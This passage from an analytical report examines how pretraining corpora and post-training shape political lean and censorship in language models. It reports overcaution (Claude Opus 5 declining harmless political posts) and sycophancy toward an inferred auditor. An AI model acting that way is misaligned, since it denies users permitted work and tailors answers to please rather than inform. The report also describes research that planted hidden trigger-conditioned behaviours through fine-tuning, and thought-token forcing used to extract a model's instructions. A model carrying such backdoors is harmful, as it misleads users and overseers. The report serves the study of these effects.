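The leftward lean that many models show on questionnaires could come from pretraining text in the same way, without any government involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured how much left-leaning and right-leaning text the corpora of three open model families contain. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the developers had trained them on different collections of mostly English text.

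They drew random samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label was used when the two disagreed. The neutral group includes centrist writing and non-political text, such as recipes.

| Corpus | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
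|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, and by much more in the post-training data. About 2.5% of post-training documents are political, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, takes up about 4 terabytes, and the example answers used in post-training take up 3 gigabytes, so Olmo 3 is trained on far more political text in pretraining.

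The ratios depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, and it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from Dolma 3, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The researchers conclude they may have undercounted left-leaning text, in which case the true ratios would be higher.

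False alarms could matter as much, because about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 are neutral. If the classifier wrongly marked just 1% of those as left-leaning, the errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. It gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles, although a typical web page is probably easier to recognise as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also counted, without using a classifier, how many articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb came from news outlets with a known political leaning. They found the same tilt in all three, which gives some reassurance.

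The left-leaning and right-leaning documents cover many of the same subjects, including climate protection, China and the workings of the US federal government. Other subjects appear mostly on one side, such as affordable housing and minority rights on the left, or taxation, gun laws and Christianity on the right. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to what a model will say about a particular policy.

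### How closely models follow their corpora

Ceron and colleagues also compared the corpora with the models by scoring both on eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, stricter immigration rules and stronger environmental protection. A corpus's score is the number of documents supporting a policy minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of the two. If 60 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 40 divided by 80, or 0.5.

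The models' scores came from 239 statements in voter questionnaires from seven European countries. The researchers gave the models 72 versions of each statement, 30 times each, for 2,160 answers per statement. A score of 1 or −1 means a model always took the same side, and a score near 0 means it switched between sides.

The average correlation between a model's scores and its corpus's scores was 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model already correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After training on example answers, Olmo 3 correlated at 0.96 with those answers, and after training on preferences, it correlated at 0.93 with the preference data. The order of the model's preferences across the eight policies was therefore largely in place before post-training began. This is the best evidence that companies don't create a model's political lean entirely in post-training.

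However, correlation does not measure how strong the positions are. If a model's scores were all a tenth as large as its corpus's, the correlation could still be 1. The base models' positions were mostly weak, partly because base models follow instructions badly, and they became stronger on most issues after post-training. The example answers also expressed a significantly stronger position than the pretraining text on five of the eight policies, and the preference data did so on three. This evidence suggests that pretraining sets the direction of many positions and post-training strengthens them.

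Each correlation is based on only eight policies, so one unusual policy can change it a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The corpora are also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. The result is consistent with models absorbing attitudes common in English web text, but it can't show that a particular model's views come from its own corpus.

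Olmo 3 is the only one of the three families with public data and models from every stage, so nobody knows whether others develop in the same way. Its base model also went through midtraining, so it reflects more than web text. For comparison, Falcon 2 had a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, which consists of web pages. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, but Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so this is more likely a failed measurement than a counterexample.

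Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight chat models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. For each case, they searched five open corpora for documents with relevant keywords and had a Llama 3 model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. They also had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans per case.

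Two versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, their training corpus. These are lower than Ceron and colleagues' figures but are based on four times as many data points. A correlation of 0.63 means that the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers. The other 60% could reflect other influences and errors in the ratings. Most of the models had no significant correlation with the views of the American public.

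Similar corpora are a problem here too. GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other open corpora well, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. The larger Llama 3 model had a correlation of 0.53 with an approximation of its training corpus and 0.48 with Democratic voters, a difference that was not statistically significant. BLOOMZ, which trained on many languages, matched none of the English corpora, perhaps because some of its positions came from text in other languages.

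Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the Olmo models and their post-training data. However, only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in one post-training dataset, and only 10 in the other, so the test was too small to detect a moderate link. The result need not conflict with Ceron and colleagues' 0.96. These counts also illustrate that post-training data may contain little on a given political subject, in which case the model relies mainly on pretraining text.

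### Filters for quality, source and legality

Developers filter the text they collect before training on it. They remove duplicates and spam, use rules or small models to select well-written text, exclude some websites, and drop material that might be illegal to use. Each of these choices could change the political balance of a corpus, even if the developers were thinking only of grammar or copyright.

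Quality filters seem to change the political balance of the text less than one might expect. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 and has a smaller share of political documents (4.9% compared with 6.0%), but its left-to-right ratio is almost the same. Ceron and colleagues found that all four of the pretraining and midtraining corpora leaned in the same direction on each of the eight policies, though the strength of the lean differed on some. On liberal economic policy, for example, the lean was roughly twice as strong in RefinedWeb and the Pile as in the two Olmo corpora, which the researchers attribute to lighter curation. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest curation as a reason why the Pile and C4, another web corpus, differ from the other three they studied.

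These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a filter, because the corpora also differ in their sources and dates. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on the unfiltered and filtered versions of one corpus and compare the resulting positions, but neither group of researchers did this.

Removing duplicates is a poor defence against state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after its makers had removed duplicates. Most of the matching documents share only passages with a state-coordinated article, so software that looks for near-identical pages would keep them.

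Filtering by source has a similar weakness. If a developer blocked every Chinese government and news site on the researchers' lists, about 88% of the matching documents would remain because they come from other sites. The developer would also lose ordinary reporting, including some of the little criticism that Chinese newspapers publish.

The more carefully a company respects copyright and paywalls, the larger the share of state media in its training data may be. Many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* has sued to keep its work out of training data. State-owned outlets depend less on subscribers and often make their articles free to read. Waight and colleagues raise the possibility of a larger state media share as a concern but did not measure it.

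In China, legal rules on training data also cover political content, and the 5% limit on prohibited material can lead companies to remove political criticism before pretraining. Chinese companies do not publish their corpora, so outsiders can't check how much they remove.

### The missing Chinese text

Much critical writing in Chinese never reaches a developer's filters. Censors have been deleting posts and articles for decades, and a web archive can only save a page that is still online when its software visits. Common Crawl's collection spans 17 years, but it is unlikely to include a post that censors removed within an hour, and developers cannot recover a missing post by improving how they select data.

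Researchers can count the state-coordinated documents in a corpus, but not the documents missing from it. Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors can write about events that mainland websites must leave out, gives some idea of the imbalance. It supplies 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX when counted by web address, and a search for copied passages finds its text in only 0.13%. Developers may add Wikipedia to their training data separately, but this would not restore the ordinary arguments, jokes and eyewitness accounts that people posted at the time.

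The experiment on Llama 2 may have picked up some of the effect of censorship. Ordinary web pages made the model more favourable to the Chinese government even after the researchers excluded documents that closely matched state-coordinated media, but those pages had still passed through censorship. To separate the effect of censorship from that of popular opinion, researchers would have to train a model on the deleted posts as well. Archives such as China Digital Times save some censored material, but their editors choose what to save, so the archives are not a random sample of what people wrote.

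Gaps in pretraining text can explain why a model lacks some facts or has a one-sided tone, but they can't explain why it withholds facts it has learned. Documents in English and other languages supply many of the missing facts, and Qwen3-32B's occasional correct answers show that a model can have learned facts that most of its answers omit.

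## How post-training teaches refusals and stated views

A model that knows a fact but usually leaves it out must have learned to do so, most likely during post-training. During pretraining a company can choose which text the model learns from, but during post-training it can train the model to give a particular answer to a particular question. Asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", a model could answer factually that the army killed protesters, or it could evade the question by apologising and offering to talk about something else. Each step of post-training can make either answer more likely, and no step requires the favoured answer to be true.

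### Example answers

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer assembles questions with finished answers, and the model learns to predict each answer word by word, much as it learned to predict web pages. For each word, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Suppose the example answer to a question about Tiananmen starts with "Sorry". If the base model gives that word a 1% chance, the loss on it is 4.6. Once training has raised the chance to 90%, the loss is 0.1. The rest of an apology is easy to predict after its first word, so learning to refuse largely means learning when to write that word.

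Whoever writes the training examples has a lot of control over the model's behaviour. China's safety standard describes human writers and reviewers, but companies increasingly leave this work to software. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* quotes a 2024 passage in which Alibaba said it had trained Qwen2 with as little human labelling as possible. The company used automated methods to obtain both example answers and preferences. The passage doesn't mention politics, so outsiders have to infer any political training from how the model responds.

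A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model a political position. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to have several hidden habits. One resulting model argued for redistributing wealth only when a user who claimed to work for the US federal government asked for a policy position. The researchers used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 training examples for each habit, and about 5% of them, or 150 to 500, displayed it. About as many were near misses, such as similar questions that didn't meet the full condition, paired with ordinary answers. The remaining 90% were unrelated to the habit.

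The near misses taught the model the limits of the behaviour. Chinese companies need to teach similar limits, because their safety standard also penalises unnecessary refusals. Until a model learns these limits, it will apply the behaviour too widely. Another of the researchers' models was supposed to quote Voldemort only to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter, but early in training it also quoted him in response to many other prompts. DeepSeek may have refused to give travel advice about part of the Great Wall for a similar reason.

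### Reward models

Judging an answer is quicker than writing one, so developers also train on comparisons. In the older method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a separate network that scores each answer, to reproduce their choices. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If raters pick an evasive answer about Tiananmen over a factual one in 88 of 100 comparisons, the evasive answer will score about 2 points higher.

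In the next step, *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the *reference model*, a copy from before this step, to prevent it from learning to write nonsense that happens to score well.

The chatbot learns to give the kind of answer that raters are instructed to prefer. Raters who follow China's Interim Measures would choose an evasive answer over a factual one, while raters who put accuracy first would do the reverse. If those following the Measures must also mark down unnecessary refusals, they could prefer the official account to either answer.

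Whether a model learns to refuse or to state falsehoods also depends on which of the two its training scores higher. When Casademunt and colleagues selected questions for their test of Qwen3-32B, they scored a refusal at 50 and an answer with false claims at 0. Training on such a scale would push a model towards refusing whenever it was not allowed to tell the truth, while scoring an approved falsehood above a refusal would push it towards denial. A change in the scoring could have produced the shift that Frank found in Qwen models, though nobody outside Alibaba knows whether it did.

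### The loss for direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each answer, it compares the probability that the current model gives the answer with the probability that the reference model gave it. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the answer's *log-ratio*. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss for one pair is:

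loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

The developer chooses β, which controls how far the model may move from the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the raters preferred the evasive answer about Tiananmen. When training starts, both log-ratios are 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The table gives invented but realistic values for what happens next.

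| | Evasive answer | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −65 | −60 |
| Log-ratio | +10 | −10 |
| Log-probability after training | −55 | −70 |

The log-ratios differ by 20, and multiplying by β reduces this to 2. Since σ(2) is 0.881, the loss falls to about 0.127. Before training, the factual answer was e^5, or about 150, times as likely as the evasive one. After training, the evasive answer is e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as the factual one.

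A large change in the probability of an answer can come from small changes in the probability of each word, because the answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If the evasive answer is 50 words long, a log-ratio of +10 means that each word has become about 22% more likely on average. Together, these small changes can reverse what the model says.

After post-training, the factual answer is less likely but still possible, and the probability of other wordings of the same facts may have fallen less. This would explain why Qwen3-32B sometimes correctly answers questions that it usually gets wrong.

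The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 give the same loss (0.127) as +10 and −10, although in the first case both answers have become less likely and answers that no rater saw have become more likely. Training a model to prefer evasion could therefore have side effects, perhaps including some of the vague or invented answers that Chinese models give.

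The same formula can turn a slight preference among raters, even one they are unaware of, into a firm stated position. Suppose raters compare an answer in favour of a minimum wage with one against it, and 55 out of 100 choose the one in favour. With β at 0.1, the average loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by about 2, which multiplies the odds of the favourable answer by 7.4. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the favourable one 88% of the time. Developers normally stop training well before this point, and raters may never compare those two answers.

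### Qwen2.5 and its base model

The formulas show only that post-training could produce refusals and stated views. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for evidence that it did by comparing the activations of a base model with those of its chat model, without reading any answers. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a prompt.

The researchers first fine-tuned a base model until its activations resembled those of the chat model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This reproduces the general effects of post-training, such as a change of tone, in the base model. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten new prompts written by Claude Opus 4.7 and measured how much the models' activations differed. A large difference on one subject suggests that post-training changed how the model handles that subject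 in particular.

For Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive questions about China had the largest gap of the 518 groups. It was 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, depending on the measure and the test. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the gap for the same group was below the average. Something in Qwen's own post-training probably produced the large gap, rather than chat training in general.

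The comparison cannot establish what that something was. Haselhorst and colleagues write that they can't tell a restriction that Alibaba installed on purpose from any other effect of post-training. In an appendix to the same paper, however, they express "high confidence" that the training was deliberate, which is more than this evidence supports. They also measured at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a large gap could precede a refusal, the official account, or just extra caution.

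Llama 2 is also an imperfect control, because it was trained on so little Chinese text that its post-training may have had little to change on Chinese politics. A multilingual model from outside China would have been a harder test. Qwen's signal was weaker than that of any of the eight models with planted behaviours, which scored from 7 to 205 standard deviations on the closest comparable measure.

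The result for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was much less clear. The gap for sensitive questions was 1.8 standard deviations above the average on one measure and 0.9 on the other, and neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The overall ranking was only about one standard deviation better than a random one. The paper describes the DeepSeek checkpoint as a base model, so even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret as evidence about post-training.

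### What Chinese base models say

A direct test would compare what Chinese base models write about sensitive subjects with the chat models' answers. There is little evidence of this kind. In 2024, *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* looked at Dolphin, a chat model that outside developers built by fine-tuning Qwen2's base models on their own data. Dolphin didn't seem to have significant Chinese restrictions, while Alibaba's own chat model reliably refused about 95 sensitive questions in English. If the refusals had come from the base model, some should have survived in Dolphin.

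This was an impression from informal testing, though, not a measured rate. Dolphin's developers may have trained away any restrictions the base model had, and the analysis does not rule out problems from pretraining. That possibility matters more for steering than for refusals, because Llama 2 picked up a slant from ordinary Chinese web pages.

In the same analysis, Alibaba's chat model refused the questions over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. It refused every time in English to discuss the detention camps in Xinjiang, and in Chinese called reports of them a complete lie. The author had chosen the questions because the model refused them in English, so the rate in Chinese was almost bound to be lower. The gap therefore does not by itself show that Alibaba wrote separate examples for the two languages, with refusals for foreigners and propaganda for citizens. Pan and Xu, who did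 not select questions this way, found more refusals in Chinese.

The chat format complicates direct tests of base models too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which is not about politics, reports that a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format, because it had never learned the format's special markers. The base model therefore got plain-text prompts and the chat model got formatted ones. On questions about its own nature, the base model used the word "experience" in 15% of its answers and the chat model in 35%. Some of that difference could come from the format rather than the training. Showing the base model a few example questions and answers first would make the comparison fairer. In a political test, those examples would have to avoid politics, or the model might copy their slant.

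Developers have also used fine-tuning to reduce refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work that fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to previously censored questions. The retrained models refused less and could still reason. This is good evidence that later training can undo a refusal, but weaker evidence about where the refusal came from, since the new training also supplied the facts. A model that had never learned those facts would improve as well. The paper concludes that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it, which seems right.

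### Qwen3's list of instructions

In February 2026, China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, published a test in which a model seemed to repeat its political training. Its researcher Alex Colville asked Qwen3, "What is China's international reputation?" Qwen3 wrote only about achievements, including renewable energy, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of building infrastructure abroad) and the reduction of poverty. The Pew Research Center had found in 2025 that opinions of China around the world were broadly negative but improving.

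Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a user who runs the model can write the first words of that reasoning and let the model continue. Earlier researchers had used this technique, called *thought token forcing*, to get a DeepSeek model to list subjects it would not discuss. Colville started Qwen3's reasoning with "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", followed by a statement that every answer had to do certain things, and the number 1 to begin a list. Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements and contributions, avoid anything negative or critical, give specific examples and write in English. The list stayed the same when Colville repeated the test.

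The obvious objection is that the opening words prompted the model to write such a list. They presuppose that fine-tuning taught the model what to say about China, and a language model will continue almost any sentence plausibly. Colville supplied the phrase "fine-tuning knowledge", so its appearance in the reasoning is not evidence that fine-tuning was the stage responsible.

Colville's comparison with other countries partly answers this objection. When the United States, Kenya or Belgium replaced China, the model's instructions to itself were to be neutral and objective. When the question was about human rights, the China list again included a ban on criticism, along with an instruction to avoid references to Western countries or their standards. The lists for other countries included instructions to give both positive and negative points. The opening words differed only in the country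 named, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. Qwen3 clearly associates China with positive treatment.

Qwen3 may have been guessing at instructions rather than recalling real ones. The web contains many articles about Chinese censorship and many official texts that praise China, and a model could use either to guess what a Chinese chatbot's rules would look like. The comparison with Kenya and Belgium doesn't rule this out, because few people write about Kenyan or Belgian rules for chatbots. Giving the same opening words to an American model would be more informative. If it also produced a list of instructions to praise China, the list would reflect a common expectation about Chinese AI and not Qwen3's training.

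China Media Project describes the method as still being tested. Its finding that Qwen3 favours China agrees with Frank's scores and with Casademunt and colleagues' results, which don't depend on forced words. The list also suggests that the model learned a general rule about tone, not only approved answers to particular questions. A general rule would explain why Qwen3 gives a one-sided answer even to a mild question like the one about China's reputation.

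### Political lean before and after post-training

Base models already state political positions, which can be compared with those of chat models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) had both kinds of model write policy recommendations for the United States, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning recommendations predominated for all the chat models and also for the base models, though the skew was generally milder in the base models. Ceron and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3's training stages suggests a similar pattern.

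The same study included two models fine-tuned towards a chosen ideology, Rightwing GPT and Leftwing GPT, and each mostly wrote recommendations that matched its ideology. So developers can use post-training to reverse a political lean from pretraining. It is harder to explain why post-training strengthens the lean to the left when developers don't intend it to.

Some early evidence suggested that training for nonpolitical goals can give models a political lean. *IssueBench* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. *IssueBench* itself tested models on realistic requests for writing help and compared the results with voters' opinions on 20 American issues. Every model was closer to Democratic voters, but the study could not determine the cause.

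*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes the idea furthest, arguing that aligning a model with its developers' principles makes a left lean unavoidable. The 2024 result about truthfulness fits this argument, but the base models fit it less well because they lean left before any alignment. Rightwing GPT shows that a developer can produce a conservative model on purpose, but not what happens when a developer trains for honesty and harmlessness alone. The paper also cites work in which models lean right on some subjects, and those exceptions would need explaining if the left lean were inevitable.

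The reward model is another possible cause. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that it keeps value biases from that model's pretraining. If some of those biases are political, a chatbot could pick up a lean during post-training that originally came from web text. Using more balanced raters would then not remove the lean entirely. Comparing the chatbot before and after post-training would also be misleading, because the lean would seem to come from post-training alone.

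Training on preferences may also teach models to agree with whoever is asking, because people tend to rate agreement highly. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models political questionnaires. All six leaned left when given no information about the person asking, with average scores between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). When the prompt presented the person as a conservative Republican, the models' answers to a set of survey questions moved right. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models assume an unidentified tester is on the left and answer accordingly.

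If so, part of the lean that researchers have measured comes from what the models inferred about the researchers. The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, and the paper treats this as evidence that models adapt to their audience. But six models are very few for a correlation, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right, whatever causes the shift. That extra room could also explain the large difference between how far the models moved in each direction.

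### Training models to be even-handed

American developers now train their chatbots not to lean politically, and Anthropic has described its method in the most detail. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company lists character traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. The company has trained on political traits since early 2024. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones.

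The training that gives Claude its traits works like the training that produces an evasive answer about Tiananmen. In both cases, a company decides what a good answer looks like and rewards the model for getting closer to it. Claude's traits discourage it from offering its own opinion on a disputed question but not from giving the facts, whereas the evasive answer leaves facts out.

To measure how evenly a model treats opposing political views, Anthropic asks it for the same thing from each side, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. Another model judges whether the two responses are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. In November 2025 the company ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. GPT-5 did so in 89% and Llama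 4 in 66%.

These scores can't be credited to character training alone. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Isolating the effect of character training would require testing the same model before and after it, without a system prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, so the grading might have favoured Claude. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, and the two models agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human raters. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends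 partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment.

More recent Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions the company's ongoing work with three outside organisations to review political conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8 across a group of tests that included political bias. With scores this close to 100%, the test can hardly distinguish one good model from another.

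OpenAI has published more about how it scores models for political bias than about how it trains them. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 subjects, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers, including those from GPT-5 models, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grading covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI wants to use such tests in training as well, but it doesn't explain what produced the improvement.

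OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased under this estimate.

Strongly worded liberal questions pulled OpenAI's models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, presenting the user as a conservative had the larger effect, but that audit measured how far a model moved, whereas OpenAI measured its distance from neutral. A model that starts slightly to the left and tends to agree with its user would produce both results. It would move further left, away from neutral, for a liberal, and right, through neutral, for a conservative.

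A model can be even-handed on these tests and still state a political position. It can write equally good essays for two parties but pick the same party whenever someone makes it choose, as GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always did when Convovo told it to name a candidate. The scores also give little evidence about politics outside the United States, which Anthropic's test barely covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% but still refused most of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of authorities in restrictive places.

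Training a model to stay out of politics can also make it refuse harmless work. When Quelle and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for social media posts, it wrote them for 83% of factual claims critical of China but only 70% of harmless political claims. A restriction that protected China would have produced the opposite pattern. Anthropic has trained its models to avoid rhetoric that someone could use for political advertising or propaganda, and a model that learned this too broadly would behave much as Opus 5 did.

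## What happens inside a model that restricts an answer

A model may give an empty or false answer about Tiananmen because it lacks the facts, which points to its pretraining text, or because it withholds them, which points to post-training. Readers can't tell which from a single answer.

Asking in a second language sometimes shows whether a model has the facts it withholds. GLM-Z1-9B, a Zhipu model that reasons before it answers, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, so it clearly had the facts. When asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. This comparison doesn't help with a model that gives the official account in every language. Researchers who have such a model's weights can instead examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see how that affects the answer.

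### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a few dozen layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, which is 4,096 numbers long in Qwen3-8B. Researchers usually treat the list for a prompt's last token as coordinates, so each prompt becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Prompts that share a feature often lie in the same part of this space, and a *direction* leads from one group of prompts to another. Suppose a model had only two activations. If harmless prompts average (1, 1) and sensitive ones average (4, 5), the difference from harmless to sensitive is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8).

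Now take a new prompt with activations h = (5, 5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives its position along the direction: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Removing the direction, which researchers call *ablation*, means subtracting that amount of it:

h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new point has a position of 0 along v, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Ablation doesn't change anything at right angles to v. If the model represented "this subject is sensitive" along v and "this happened in Beijing" at right angles to it, ablation would erase only the first. If both lay along v, ablation would erase both.

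Ablation is a causal test. If a model stops refusing when researchers remove one direction but keeps refusing when they remove others, that direction contributes to the refusal. Finding only that a direction differs between two groups of prompts is much weaker evidence.

### Why a perfect probe proves little

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to find a direction that separates two groups of activations. Frank trained probes on nine models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. The training set contained 24 prompts on six sensitive subjects and 24 matched prompts on comparable subjects outside China. In all nine models, the probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested.

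Perfect probe scores do not show that models have a built-in detector for Chinese political sensitivity. Probes on Qwen3-8B also scored 100% when separating questions about food from questions about technology. They scored 100% at nearly every layer even after Frank shuffled the labels at random, which left nothing to detect.

The perfect score was all but guaranteed, because 48 points are far too few to make a probe fail in 4,096 dimensions. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, whichever of them are labelled "sensitive". With four points it can fail, for example when the opposite corners of a square share a label. Each added dimension allows one more point to be separated this way.

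Frank therefore trained the probes on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes now scored close to chance, about 50%, with shuffled labels, and between 93.8% and 100% with the true labels in the eight models Frank reports. This is evidence that the models represent the six subjects in a similar way. The scores are somewhat inflated, though, because Frank chose each model's best layer after seeing the results. GLM-4-9B scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged 78.8% over a range of layers fixed in advance. Some of the tests also used only two prompts.

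A probe can work on new subjects without detecting a restriction. The probe on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, though there is no reason to think Microsoft trained the model to protect the Chinese government. The matched prompts were about other places, so the probes may have learned little more than to recognise questions about China.

### Removing the political direction

Frank next removed the political direction from four models. In three of them (GLM-4-9B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-mini) most answers were then accurate or partly factual, and none described the wrong event. Frank concludes that these models already contained the facts and that the direction had only kept those facts out of their answers.

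The numbers support a weaker claim. Frank had people classify 32 answers from before the removal and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, partly factual ones from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Nearly half of the answers were already accurate before the removal, so it had little to restore. Also, one of the three models is American.

To check that the effect was specific to the political direction, Frank removed unrelated directions, such as one for formal language and one chosen at random. Removing these never changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points, while removing the political direction ended refusals altogether. The comparison provides almost no evidence for the DeepSeek model, because it had refused only two of 48 prompts to begin with, and removing an unrelated direction changed its rate by the equivalent of two prompts.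 Qwen3-8B is a better test because it had refused 17 of 72 prompts, and removing an unrelated direction never changed that count by more than about two prompts.

Qwen3-8B was also the model that confused historical events when the political direction was removed. It stopped refusing, but it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party. Of 96 answers, 39% were about the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and 1% were accurate. Some interventions were strong enough to make the text incoherent, which explains some of the failures but not the fluent wrong answers.

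Frank's explanation is that this model stores facts about Tiananmen along the same direction as the restriction. The choice of matched prompts suggests a simpler possibility, which is that the direction partly represents "this is about China". Removing it would then shift the model's answer to a famous historical event somewhere else, and Pearl Harbor would be a reasonable guess. On either account, the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but it can't show whether Qwen3-8B contains information about what happened in 1989.

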